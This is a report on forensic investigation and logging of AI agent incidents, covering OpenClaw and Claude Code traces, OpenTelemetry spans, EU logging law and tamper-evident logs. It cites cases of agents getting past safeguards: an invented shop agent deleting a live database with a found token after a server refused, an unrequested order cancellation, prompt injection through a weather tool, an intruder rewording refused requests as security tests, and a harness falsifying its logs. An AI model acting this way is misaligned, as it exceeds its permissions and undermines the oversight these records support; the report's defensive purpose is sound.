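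These questions are unlikely to pose problems for digest checks and custody records. The newer, agent-specific methods have a mixed record. Gruber and Hilgert published their data, their code and a tool that extracts OpenClaw's records, so another expert can repeat the examination. But they tested only one version on one operating system, left out memory and network traffic, and studied a program that was changing quickly. They checked their general scheme for classifying agent evidence against published findings on only two other systems. This is a reasonable start for a new field, but weak evidence of general acceptance.

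The error rate is the hardest part. In 2004, Carrier and Spafford listed the errors that researchers should measure, such as linking a cause to the wrong effect, missing a real link or putting two events in the wrong order. To measure these errors for agents, researchers would have to stage runs in which they know exactly what happened, give examiners only the ordinary records, and count the examiners' mistakes.

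*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs conventional intrusions from damaged logs. A language model proposes the missing links, and fixed rules accept a link only if it matches surviving records, such as the same network connection or file. The system can keep an unconfirmed link as a lead, but it adds a penalty that is larger for less plausible links. When the total penalty gets too high, it stops and reports insufficient evidence. In tests on four datasets, this reduced the rate of fabricated attack paths from 61.5% to 6.4%. When the researchers wiped 70% of the targeted logs, the system found less, but 95.7% of its investigations stopped safely instead of inventing a chain of events. These figures hold only if at least one independent source of records survives, and they describe attacks on ordinary computers, so an expert could not quote them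 for an inquiry into an agent's decisions.

Investigators can already measure the error in parts of an agent inquiry, as the Hugging Face investigators did for their coverage and estimated times. They can do the same for replays. If an agent repeats the harmful step in nine out of ten replays, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%, which is too wide for a precise claim. More replays would narrow the interval, but it accounts only for chance variation. An expert would still have to defend the copy of the model and the servers used in the replays.

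## What traces does an agent leave, and where are they kept?

Most of an agent's traces are ordinary files on the machine where its harness runs. Gruber and Hilgert give the most detailed description of such files. They studied OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own machine and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, control a browser, send email, schedule jobs and start subagents.

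Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then installed and configured the program on a virtual Linux machine, sent text and voice messages, added calendar events and started subagents, one action at a time. After each action, a script compared the disk with its previous state and listed the files that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, content or timestamp. They filtered out the system's background changes, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed. The vast majority of the agent's data was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The runtime logs were in the system's folder for temporary files.

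This map goes out of date quickly. The study examined version 2026.2.2-3, which kept each conversation in a separate file, while newer OpenClaw documentation describes a database for each agent. According to that documentation, when OpenClaw runs on a remote machine, the database is stored there. An examiner who seizes only the user's laptop may therefore miss the conversations.

### Five kinds of evidence

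Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five kinds, which they nickname the brain, the DNA, the memory, the ears and mouth, and the hands.

| Kind | What it helps to establish | Main records in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the agent reached its decisions | Reasoning text in transcripts, changes of model |
| Configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings and their backups, persona files, credentials |
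| Knowledge | What the agent knew | Memory files, user profile, search index |
| Communication | Who told it what, and what they could see | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
| Actions | What it did | Tool calls and results, schedules, subagent records |

Configuration is mostly fixed in advance, while knowledge builds up as the agent works, and the agent often writes it. A transcript belongs under several headings. The researchers checked the scheme against two earlier studies, of AutoGen and the ChatGPT phone app. Every AI-specific trace in those studies fitted, but the categories are so broad that few traces could fall outside them. The scheme is more useful as a checklist, because an examiner who finds nothing under "reasoning" knows to ask why.

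### The transcript and the files around it

Session transcripts are the richest source. Each line is a record with its own identifier and that of its parent, the record it follows from, so an examiner can start at any action and work backwards. When a session is deleted, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but adds "deleted" and the time to the file's name and removes the session from its index, so an examiner who relied on the index would miss the file.

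A tool call leaves two records in the transcript. The first contains the tool's name, the inputs and a call identifier. The second repeats the identifier and adds the output, the time and whether there was an error. For shell commands, it may also include the duration and exit code. The runtime log separately records when each tool started and finished, under the same identifier. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has altered the transcript.

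OpenClaw also keeps old copies of its settings file, each with the date of its last change. An examiner can estimate the settings at the time of an incident from the latest copy dated before it. Comparing successive copies shows what changed, for instance whether somebody loosened the agent's permissions the week before the incident.

OpenClaw stores an agent's memory mostly as plain text: a file of notes for each day, a profile of the user, and a curated memory file that OpenClaw inserts into the model's standing instructions. It stores schedules as a file of job definitions and a run history for each job. When the agent starts a subagent, the parent's transcript contains the assigned task and the new session's identifier, and the subagent's own transcript often remains on disk.

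### How long the records last

Some of these records disappear within a day. The table gives default periods for OpenClaw and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Record | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's register of subagent runs | At most about an hour after the entry is created |
| OpenClaw's runtime logs | 24 hours |
| Claude Code transcripts on the user's machine | 30 days |
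| Claude Code memory files | Until the user deletes them |
| Anthropic's copy, business customers | 30 days |
| Anthropic's copy, consumer accounts | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows use for improving models |

Under the 24-hour limit, the runtime log of an incident on Friday evening may be gone when the examiner arrives on Monday. That log is the independent check on the transcript. In Gruber and Hilgert's tests, it also listed the tools the model could use in each run, which the other files do not reliably preserve. A very busy agent could lose entries even sooner, because OpenClaw starts a new log file at 100 megabytes and keeps no more than five old ones, according to its *Logging* page.

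A business customer who has lost the local copy of a transcript may not be able to get it from Anthropic, since both copies last 30 days by default. Some organisations arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing after the response. Even then, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic may keep sessions flagged for a policy violation for up to two years, so asking the provider may still turn up a record. Anthropic explains in its documentation that users can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts. Claude Code stores the transcripts it writes unencrypted, including any password that passed through a tool, so examiners need to guard their copies.

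### Did the user ask for it?

Gruber and Hilgert propose four labels for an action, depending on whether the user instructed it directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or the evidence does not show which of these happened.

Suppose the owner of the invented shop also uses OpenClaw. One Monday, a supplier writes to confirm that the shop has cancelled its packaging order. The owner says nobody asked for the cancellation. The examiner could proceed as follows.

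1. A search for the supplier's address finds the tool call that sent the cancellation. The matching result has a time of 06:02 and no error.
2. The parent identifiers lead back to a message labelled "user": "Deal with the late packaging order." An examiner who stopped here would conclude that the owner had given the instruction.
3. The session index shows that this was a subagent's session and identifies the session that started it. In a subagent's transcript, the "user" is the parent agent.
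4. The parent's transcript contains the call that started the subagent, with the same sentence as its task. A scheduled job had started the parent session at 06:00, with no message from a person beforehand.
5. The call that created the job is in the owner's main conversation, three weeks earlier. Just before it is a Telegram message from the owner's account: "Keep an eye on late orders for me."

The agent derived the scheduled job from an ambiguous instruction. The cancellation is harder to label, because it could be either a very generous reading of "keep an eye on" or something the agent started by itself. The examiner's report should set out the whole chain so that readers who disagree with the label can see the basis for it.

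A memory file could change the explanation for the cancellation. If it contains the line "cancel packaging orders more than ten days late", the examiner has to find out who wrote it. If the agent added the line after a message from the owner, it was close to following a direct instruction when it cancelled the order.

Missing records tend to make an agent look more independent than it was. Without the three-week-old conversation, the trail would end at a job that no person seems to have requested. The right label would then be "not settled", because someone may have made a request whose record is missing. The Telegram message identifies only an account, and somebody else could have been holding the phone.

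The examiner must also distinguish what the agent wrote from what the owner could see. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the user, while the reasoning and tool calls stay in the transcript. Even a visible record can be easy to overlook. In *With or Without Logs*, Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026) staged an attack in which a weather service hid instructions in its reply to a coding assistant. When the attack worked, the user saw a note that the assistant had read a file and what looked like a repeated weather request. The rest was in collapsed sections.

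### What the files leave out

OpenClaw does not store the model's context window. It sometimes saves a report of which files it inserted and how many characters each contributed, but the report may describe only the latest state. Claude Code can keep more, because its transcripts can include the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the instruction files it loaded.

When OpenClaw compacts a conversation, it adds an entry to the transcript with the summary and the point from which it kept later messages, according to OpenClaw Playbook, a third-party guide. The full conversation stays on disk, so an examiner can compare the two and see which instructions are missing from the summary.

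The guide also describes pruning, in which OpenClaw removes old tool results from a request just before sending it to the model and leaves the transcript unchanged. This is worse for an investigation because the transcript may still contain results the model no longer had, such as a server's refusal of a command early in a long run. An examiner would have to work out from OpenClaw's settings what it had probably removed.

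When the agent reads or edits a memory file with its tools, the transcript captures the content, so an examiner can recover many earlier versions. But if the owner changes the file in a text editor, the transcript does not record the edit because no tool call takes place. The examiner may still be able to detect the edit by comparing versions. If the agent wrote one version on Tuesday and read a different one on Thursday, something outside its file tools changed the file in between. This narrows down when the file changed but does not identify who changed it.

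OpenClaw's record of the model's reasoning may be incomplete, and no local setting can fix this. OpenClaw can save only what the provider returns, which for Claude, Gemini and Codex is a summary and an encrypted version of the rest.

Neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex exposes the model's random seed or sampling settings, so nobody can replay a session exactly (*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, 2026).

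### When there is no transcript

An earlier study, *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024), shows what remains when the harness keeps no record. The researchers gave two agents three small tasks on a Windows machine, such as writing a program to count prime numbers.

The disk showed that someone had installed AutoGen, and when. Network traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but encryption hid the content. Memory sometimes contained a response from the model, but not consistently across tasks. The researchers could recover the person's opening request from the script on disk, but could not tell whether a person or an agent had written the messages that followed. In OpenClaw, investigators can often tell within minutes from parent identifiers and subagent records.

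Two years later, Satter and colleagues, from the same laboratory, recovered much more from memory. Their method relies on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The protocol's messages have a fixed structure, and a request and its response share an identifier. The researchers' software searches a copy of the computer's memory for that structure, discards fragments that break the protocol's rules and pairs requests with their responses.

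The researchers tested Codex and GitHub Copilot with three prompts in each of six set-ups. When they ran each set-up separately, they recovered the matching messages for all 18 prompts. When they ran everything on one machine before copying its memory, they recovered 12 of 18, probably because later activity had overwritten some of the messages. So a missing message does not show that the agent made no call. The method also works only if someone copies the memory before the machine restarts, and it would miss a command that the harness ran directly, without the protocol. The messages may not include timestamps, so their order is partly guesswork.

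### An intruder's sessions

In a case that security researchers reported in June 2026, the local files survived almost intact because the owner of a compromised server had copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the intruder had been running Claude Code and Codex on the server, so the folder contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the prompts, the tools used, the model's reasoning and any policy violations. The researchers couldn't read them all by hand, so they had Claude write a program to sort them.

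Some of the sessions belonged to a software developer rather than the intruder. File dates showed that the copy of Claude Code had been in use for months before the break-in. When OALABS put the sessions in order, they found that the copy had belonged to the developer, who used it for website design. Someone compromised the developer's machine on 2 February and copied the whole installation to another server two weeks later, so the store held both the developer's work and the intruder's attacks. An examiner who treated it as one person's history could have blamed the developer for the attacks.

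The store also held sessions from several months before the compromise, although Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. A longer retention setting would explain this. Examiners should still look for transcripts older than 30 days.

The prompts help show who decided what. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the intruder preferred vague orders such as "recon this" and let Claude work out the details. On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, the intruder directly instructed the attacks, while Claude derived many of the steps. The sessions also contain evidence of the intruder's intent. After a refusal, the intruder typically reworded the request as an authorised security test and tried again.

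The intruder also asked Claude to edit a CV that included a full name and education history, and later confirmed a home internet address to the agent. Few investigators will find such identifying details, but recovered agent logs are no longer unusual. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's Talos security group of prompt histories that attackers had accidentally exposed. The histories came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

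The OALABS files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies, and Claude had estimated what the stolen data might be worth. Nothing in the logs confirmed that the intruder made money from it. A sale arranged by phone or in another chat program would have left no trace in the agents' sessions.

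## What should be logged before an incident?

An organisation that runs agents can choose what to log before an incident based on the questions an inquiry would ask. Ezell and colleagues advise developers and deployers to store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. They also recommend recording timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and an identifier for the component involved.

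This is good advice, but it is easy to follow only in part, because people tend to think of the input as just what the user typed. The table lists a minimum record more explicitly, and what each item would settle in the invented shop's case.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The full text sent to the model at each step | Whether the warning about customers was still there when the agent used the token |
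| The model's output, with any reasoning | How the agent interpreted the refusal |
| Model version, harness version and sampling settings | Which model the provider should preserve, and how to set up replays |
| Descriptions of the available tools | Whether the agent had a way to ask a person first |
| Arguments, result and error message of each tool call | What the agent tried to delete, and how the server worded its refusal |
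| The account or token used, and who granted it | Whether the owner gave the agent administrator's rights or the agent found them |
| Approvals, with what the person saw and answered | Whether anyone agreed to the deletion |
| Links between parent and subagent sessions | How narrow the subagent's search was |
| Each compaction, with the text before and after | When the warning disappeared |
| Changes on systems outside the harness | That the deleted database held current orders |

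The log needs the full text sent to the model, not only a transcript, because compaction and pruning remove text from the model's input and memory files add to it. To record changes on other systems, the shop would have to turn on its live server's log of administrative commands and keep it where the administrator's token gives no access.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a paper about benchmark tests, also recommends logging the conditions that stop a run and the scoring program's input, rubric and decision. In the Hugging Face case, these logs would have shown that the scoring never checked how an agent obtained its flag.

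*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents if one effectively continues another. Suppose the shop starts a new session each morning, and the agent begins by reading the previous day's notes. Unless the log identifies the notes it read, an investigator may not realise that Tuesday's mistake came from Monday's session.

### Traces and spans

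Engineers who run large web services often use a trace to follow one request through many programs. A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation. A span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it (its parent) and a set of named values called attributes. All the spans in a trace share a trace identifier, so software can group them and use the parent identifiers to arrange them as a tree.

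According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts a new tree for each user prompt, with model calls and tool calls as branches. A subagent's calls sit under the tool call that started it. Each tool span has separate child spans for waiting on a permission decision and for execution, so an investigator can see whether a command ran immediately or waited forty seconds for an answer.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

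OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises traces and other records of running software. Its conventions for generative AI give attributes common names, so that one program can read another's records. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release.

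OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing software should not switch to newer versions of the conventions by default. Logs from the same month may therefore use different names for the same thing, so an investigator should check which version each log follows.

In the April 2026 version, the span for an agent's run has attributes for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation, the sampling settings and the random seed, if the request included one. It also has separate attributes for the model requested and the model that responded, which are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" in OpenTelemetry's examples. The investigator needs the second name when asking the provider to preserve the model.

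Most of the content is "opt-in", so software that follows the conventions leaves it out until someone turns it on. This applies to the standing instructions, input and output messages, full definitions of the available tools, tool arguments and tool results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives three reasons: content can be expensive to store, regulations may restrict it, and people who are allowed to see operational data are often not allowed to see users' data. Developers who want the content can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span, which it recommends for production.

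Even with content recording turned on, the record may be incomplete because software can still shorten or filter the messages. The conventions also define a tool's result as what the tool returns when it succeeds. For a failed call, the span has an error type, such as "timeout", and a status that can include a description of the error. The software that writes the span determines how much of the server's own wording is included.

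Claude Code has similar gaps. Tracing is off by default, and even when it is on, it omits prompts and tool content unless the user changes three more settings. Claude Code records a tool's output only if the call succeeds, so the refusal at step 4 of the shop's run could be missing even with all these settings on. A more detailed mode can record the complete standing instructions, and does so again after each compaction, but Anthropic tells customers to use it only for debugging, not in production.

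A trace that omits content can still help. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) in each model call's input. If the count falls from 180,000 to 20,000 between two calls in the same conversation, the harness has probably compacted the conversation, although the numbers don't show what it dropped.

Support for these records is growing. Anthropic began a public beta of trace export for its API in October 2026, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). Adding recording code to each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have a team of agents do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the results.

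### One tool call as a span

At step 6 of the shop's run, the agent's delete command could produce this record:

| Field | Value | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7c1e… | Yes |
| Span identifier, parent | b2, a9 | Yes |
| Start, end | 14:02:10, 14:02:13 | Yes |
| gen_ai.operation.name | execute_tool | Yes |
| gen_ai.tool.name | run_command | Yes |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | call_0412 | Yes |
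| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | Delete "orders_copy", using the old script's settings and token | No |
| gen_ai.tool.call.result | Database deleted | No |

An investigator can learn from the default fields only that the agent ran some command for three seconds and that no error was recorded. The optional fields show the command. To find out which server the command reached, the investigator would check the result of the earlier call in which the agent read the script, and then the live server's log.

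The trace also leads to the model call that requested the command. If the shop had turned on logging of output messages, the reasoning recorded there would be evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Earlier spans show where the agent could have stopped, but not what would have happened if it had.

The record does not show who owned the token or whether anyone approved the command. In a commentary on the conventions, TinyFish similarly objects that they identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. An organisation can add its own attributes for this, but it has to define them carefully.

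Anthropic's add-ins for Microsoft Office record an "accept decision" for each tool call, but this only shows whether the add-in required approval when the tool started, not how the user answered. For calls marked "deferred", the add-in may ask later or not at all. For calls marked "auto_accept", it can still prompt the user during the run, and if the user declines, the span may still report success. An investigator therefore can't assume that "auto_accept" means nobody was asked, or that any other value means the user approved. The add-ins also log every outside connector's tool as "mcp_tool", so the investigator has to work out from the inputs which tool it was.

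### Identifiers that travel with a request

A trace stops wherever the next program does not receive the identifiers. Programs pass them on in a short text called a "traceparent", which contains the trace identifier and the calling span's identifier. The receiving program can then record its own spans under the calling span. An accepted proposal for the Model Context Protocol puts the traceparent in the message's "_meta" field, under a fixed name, so that different tool servers look for it in the same place.

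*Server Context*, in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Ruby library, explains that the library passes trace identifiers through unchanged but does not connect to OpenTelemetry, so the tool server's developer must copy them into the server's logs.

When tracing is on, Claude Code also passes the traceparent to the shell commands it runs. A typical database client would probably ignore it. In the shop's case, the identifier would then get no further than the shell, and the investigator would have to match the deletion to the live server's log by time and network address. If the agent had used a tool server that logged the identifier, the investigator could find the matching entry with one search. When an organisation sends Claude Code's traffic through its own proxy, these identifiers are off by default, even for shell commands, and the organisation has to turn them back on.

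The other common obstacle is that two systems use different identifiers for the same session. The Office add-ins do not send their session identifier to the model provider, so the customer cannot use it to find the session in the provider's logs. Anthropic's workaround is to search for the identifier of one completed model call instead. This works only if the service that handled the call recorded the same identifier, and the session can be attributed to a person only if that service also identifies its users. Running one harmless request through the whole system and trying to find it in every log takes little effort and can reveal such problems before an incident.

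### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use.

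Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 gives a similar duty to deployers, the organisations that use the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the period as at least six months.

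None of these three duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing, among other reasons, delays in preparing technical standards. The law firm Steptoe explains that the amendment postponed the whole group of provisions that includes the three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

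Even then, a company could comply with the duty to log and still be unable to reconstruct an agent's run. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record. A log could serve the purposes in Article 12 without containing the model's input at each step. An agent that frees up disk space for a shop is probably not high-risk anyway, and neither are most coding agents.

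The six-month minimum is more useful. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked another company, and its table of events goes back to 20 April. If OpenAI had kept everything for only 30 days, the default for Claude Code's transcripts, it would have lost the records from the first two months.

Standards bodies are working on the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says organisations are meant to use it with a risk management system. A European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to the ISO/IEC standard and is meant to support compliance with the Act. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft covers risk management activities to identify the events worth logging. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture*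 (2026) reports that neither standard was final in June 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the international standard 2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft.

Choosing which events to log by risk makes sense for a system with a narrow purpose. It works less well for an agent that can run arbitrary commands, because a company that did not foresee a failure will probably not have logged the events leading up to it. The shop might well have logged every deletion but not every compaction.

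In the United States, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is more specific than Article 12. One of its controls requires audit records to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the people or other entities involved. The span above would satisfy much of this. But NIST designed the control for information systems in general, and it does not require a record of the model's input or reasoning.

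### The case for recording less

Storage is the easiest objection to answer. If each action in the Claude run with 1,881 actions and two compactions added 2 kilobytes of text, storing each addition once would take about 3.8 megabytes. Storing the model's entire input at every step would take about 1.2 gigabytes, because each input repeats the earlier ones. This estimate assumes that the compactions split the run into three equal parts of 627 steps and that each part started almost empty. Each part would then take 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 627) kilobytes, or about 394 megabytes.

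A harness can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once. For each model call, it records what it added to or removed from the previous input, along with a digest of the full input. An investigator can then rebuild any input and check it against its digest.

Companies with many runs often cut costs by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. This is fine for measuring average speed, but an inquiry needs one particular run, and a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. Keeping only runs that end in an error would not have helped the shop, because its agent reported success. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software can offer a hook, a piece of the developer's own code that receives the messages, and should call it even for spans that sampling discards. A company could then sample its performance data and still keep every run's messages.

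Privacy is a much stronger objection. Anthropic warns that the Outlook add-in's records can contain emails, names and meeting details of people other than the user. They can also contain a draft the user decided not to send, because the add-in records a tool's input when the tool starts. Those other people may not know that an agent read their messages. A complete log is also an attractive target for thieves, and a leak could do more harm than many of the incidents the log would help explain.

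The argument for logging full text is that nobody knows in advance which part will matter. In the shop's case, it was one sentence about customers. Shortening long entries is a poor compromise for the same reason. The Office add-ins cut each prompt, tool input and tool output at 4,000 characters by default, so if the agent reads a long file, the line that misled it may be missing from the log. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for investigators and putting redacted versions in incident reports. This seems reasonable for an agent that can delete data, send messages or spend money, provided that few people can open the full logs and the company deletes them on a fixed date. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the default fields may be enough.

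Logs should not contain passwords or access tokens in plain text. At step 5, the result of the agent's tool call contains the administrator's token, and a complete log would store a working copy of it. Blanking it out would remove useful evidence, such as the matching credentials that helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their inquiries. The harness could instead replace each token with its digest, which two companies could compare without revealing the token to anyone who read the logs. This is safe for long random tokens, but an attacker could recover a short password by computing the digests of likely guesses. The digest of a short password should therefore also depend on a secret key, and only companies that share the key can compare results. The replacement has to happen before the log is written, and OpenTelemetry's hook allows this because it can change the content before the software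 records it.

Some customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the model provider keeps nothing after it responds. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want one, because the provider can't leak or hand over data it doesn't have. But the provider then can't search its records for similar incidents, and the customer's log may be the only account of the run. The log should keep the encrypted part of the model's reasoning, because the provider may be able to decrypt it for an inquiry and no other copy may exist.

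## How can logs be protected from alteration?

A complete log is useful only if an investigator can trust it. Somebody may change an entry later, or the program may write a false one. Cryptography is very good at exposing later changes but does almost nothing about entries that were false from the start. To check those, the investigator needs a second record from somewhere the agent could not reach.

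### Hash chains

The digests that examiners use to check their copies can also bind the entries of a log together. In a hash chain, the logging program computes a digest for each entry from the entry's text and the previous digest:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, H is the function that computes digests, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

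Suppose the invented shop's harness logs three entries this way, and someone later deletes the words "and finds a token" from the second entry. The digests below are made up and shortened.

| Entry | Original text | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server refuses the delete command | 4f1c | 4f1c |
| 2 | Agent reads an old script and finds a token | 9a07 | d35e |
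| 3 | Agent sends the command again | c2b8 | 71f0 |

An investigator who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch at entry 2. If the editor also replaces the stored digest of entry 2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose stored digest depends on 9a07. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every digest from entry 2 to the end. This takes a fraction of a second, since anyone can compute H, and produces a valid chain. An investigator can then detect the edit only if somebody else kept a copy of the old final digest, c2b8.

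An investigator can use a hash chain to prove that a log's entries and their order have not changed since a given digest was computed, provided the investigator got that digest from a source that someone tampering with the log could not alter.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain alone on a synthetic log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited or deleted an entry at each of ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at nine. It missed the change to the last entry because no later digest depends on that entry. The test must have assumed an attacker who leaves the later digests unchanged, because one who recomputed them would have escaped detection every time.

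### Keys that change with every entry

A secret key stops outsiders from recomputing the chain, but an agent that takes over the logging machine can also take the key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation to protect the entries written before such a takeover.

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A_0.
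2. For each entry j, the logger extends the hash chain and computes an authentication code for the new digest with the current key, A_j. Only someone with that key can compute the code.
3. The logger computes the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

Nobody can run H backwards, so someone who has the current key cannot compute the earlier ones from it. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute every key and check the whole log.

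If an agent takes over the logger just after entry 900, it finds only the key for entry 901, so it cannot forge any of the first 900 entries. It can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at the next check. The agent can write whatever it likes with valid codes from entry 901 onwards. The protection of earlier entries is called forward security, and it is useful to an investigator because those entries should include the steps by which the agent gained control.

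Schneier and Kelsey designed the method for machines that are often offline. They point out that a machine with a reliable connection can instead send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most agents can't work without a connection to their model, so their operators can usually do this and use the changing keys only during outages.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the latest digest of a hash chain, an investigator needs data about every later entry. A Merkle tree allows the same check with much less data. The logging program computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until only one digest, the root, remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* uses a four-record example to show how changing any record alters every digest above it, including the root.

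An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. In a log of four entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of the digest of entry 4 and the joint digest of entries 1 and 2. The investigator computes the digest of entry 3, combines it with the digest of entry 4, combines the result with the joint digest, and checks that the final digest matches a root obtained from a trusted source.

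Doubling the size of the log adds only one digest to the proof that an entry is in it. For a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰), the proof needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, report that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that an event is in a log of 80 million events, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

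A company can therefore prove that one entry is in its log without handing over the rest, which partly answers the privacy objection to complete logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events receives only the keys to those three.

Crosby and Wallach also describe a consistency proof, which compares two versions of the log. Suppose an auditor has Monday's root, which covers three entries, and Friday's root, which covers seven. The logger supplies a few digests that let the auditor rebuild both roots. If the rebuilt roots match the ones the auditor has, Friday's log still begins with Monday's three entries, unchanged and in the same order. A logger that had rewritten one of those entries could not produce such a proof.

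Certificate Transparency uses both kinds of proof. It keeps public logs of the certificates that verify websites' identities, so that site owners can discover any wrongly issued for their sites. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of log to an agent's actions.

### Witnesses, write-once storage and trusted hardware

A dishonest logger can keep two versions of a log and show each to a different person. Each version passes every check, so people can detect the fork only by comparing the roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore have users of the log pass each signed root to outside auditors, who compare what they have received. At least one auditor must be honest. The auditors can prove that a particular version of the log existed by a certain time, but they can't restore the log if the operator loses it.

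Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a root on a public blockchain after every 100 events. In their tests, comparing logs with the published roots exposed all ten forks, while the chain and the tree alone exposed none. An attacker can still rewrite anything logged since the last published root, up to 100 seconds of activity at one event per second. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

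They think a blockchain is justified mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. Otherwise, a timestamping service or an ordinary public log may be simpler and cheaper. The shop could get most of the benefit by emailing the root to its accountant every hour.

Digests can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it. To prevent deletion, Schneier and Kelsey recommend media that can't be erased, such as write-once disks or paper printouts. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Storage that blocks changes until a set date has much the same effect, as long as the agent's account can't change the date. This guarantees that any record that reached the storage is still there.

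Trusted hardware protects the logging program itself. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the operating system can't read or modify. The processor computes a digest of the program and includes it in a signed statement called an attestation. A remote party can check the attestation to confirm that a particular program is running on genuine hardware. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that this doesn't establish that the program is harmless. Somebody still has to audit its source code and confirm that the code produces the attested digest.

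*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents at the lowest of three privilege levels in a protected virtual machine. A more privileged layer keeps the log, so a compromised agent can't overwrite it. Omega does not defend against physical attacks or against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

Attestation is harder when the model runs on a provider's servers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs of computation and repeated execution by several parties, and finds that none is sufficient for agents that reach their model through an API. A proxy inside trusted hardware can attest to what the agent and the provider sent each other, but it has to process every request unencrypted.

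### A valid log can still be false

All these methods protect what the logging program wrote. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when that program writes something false. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify it during the run. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

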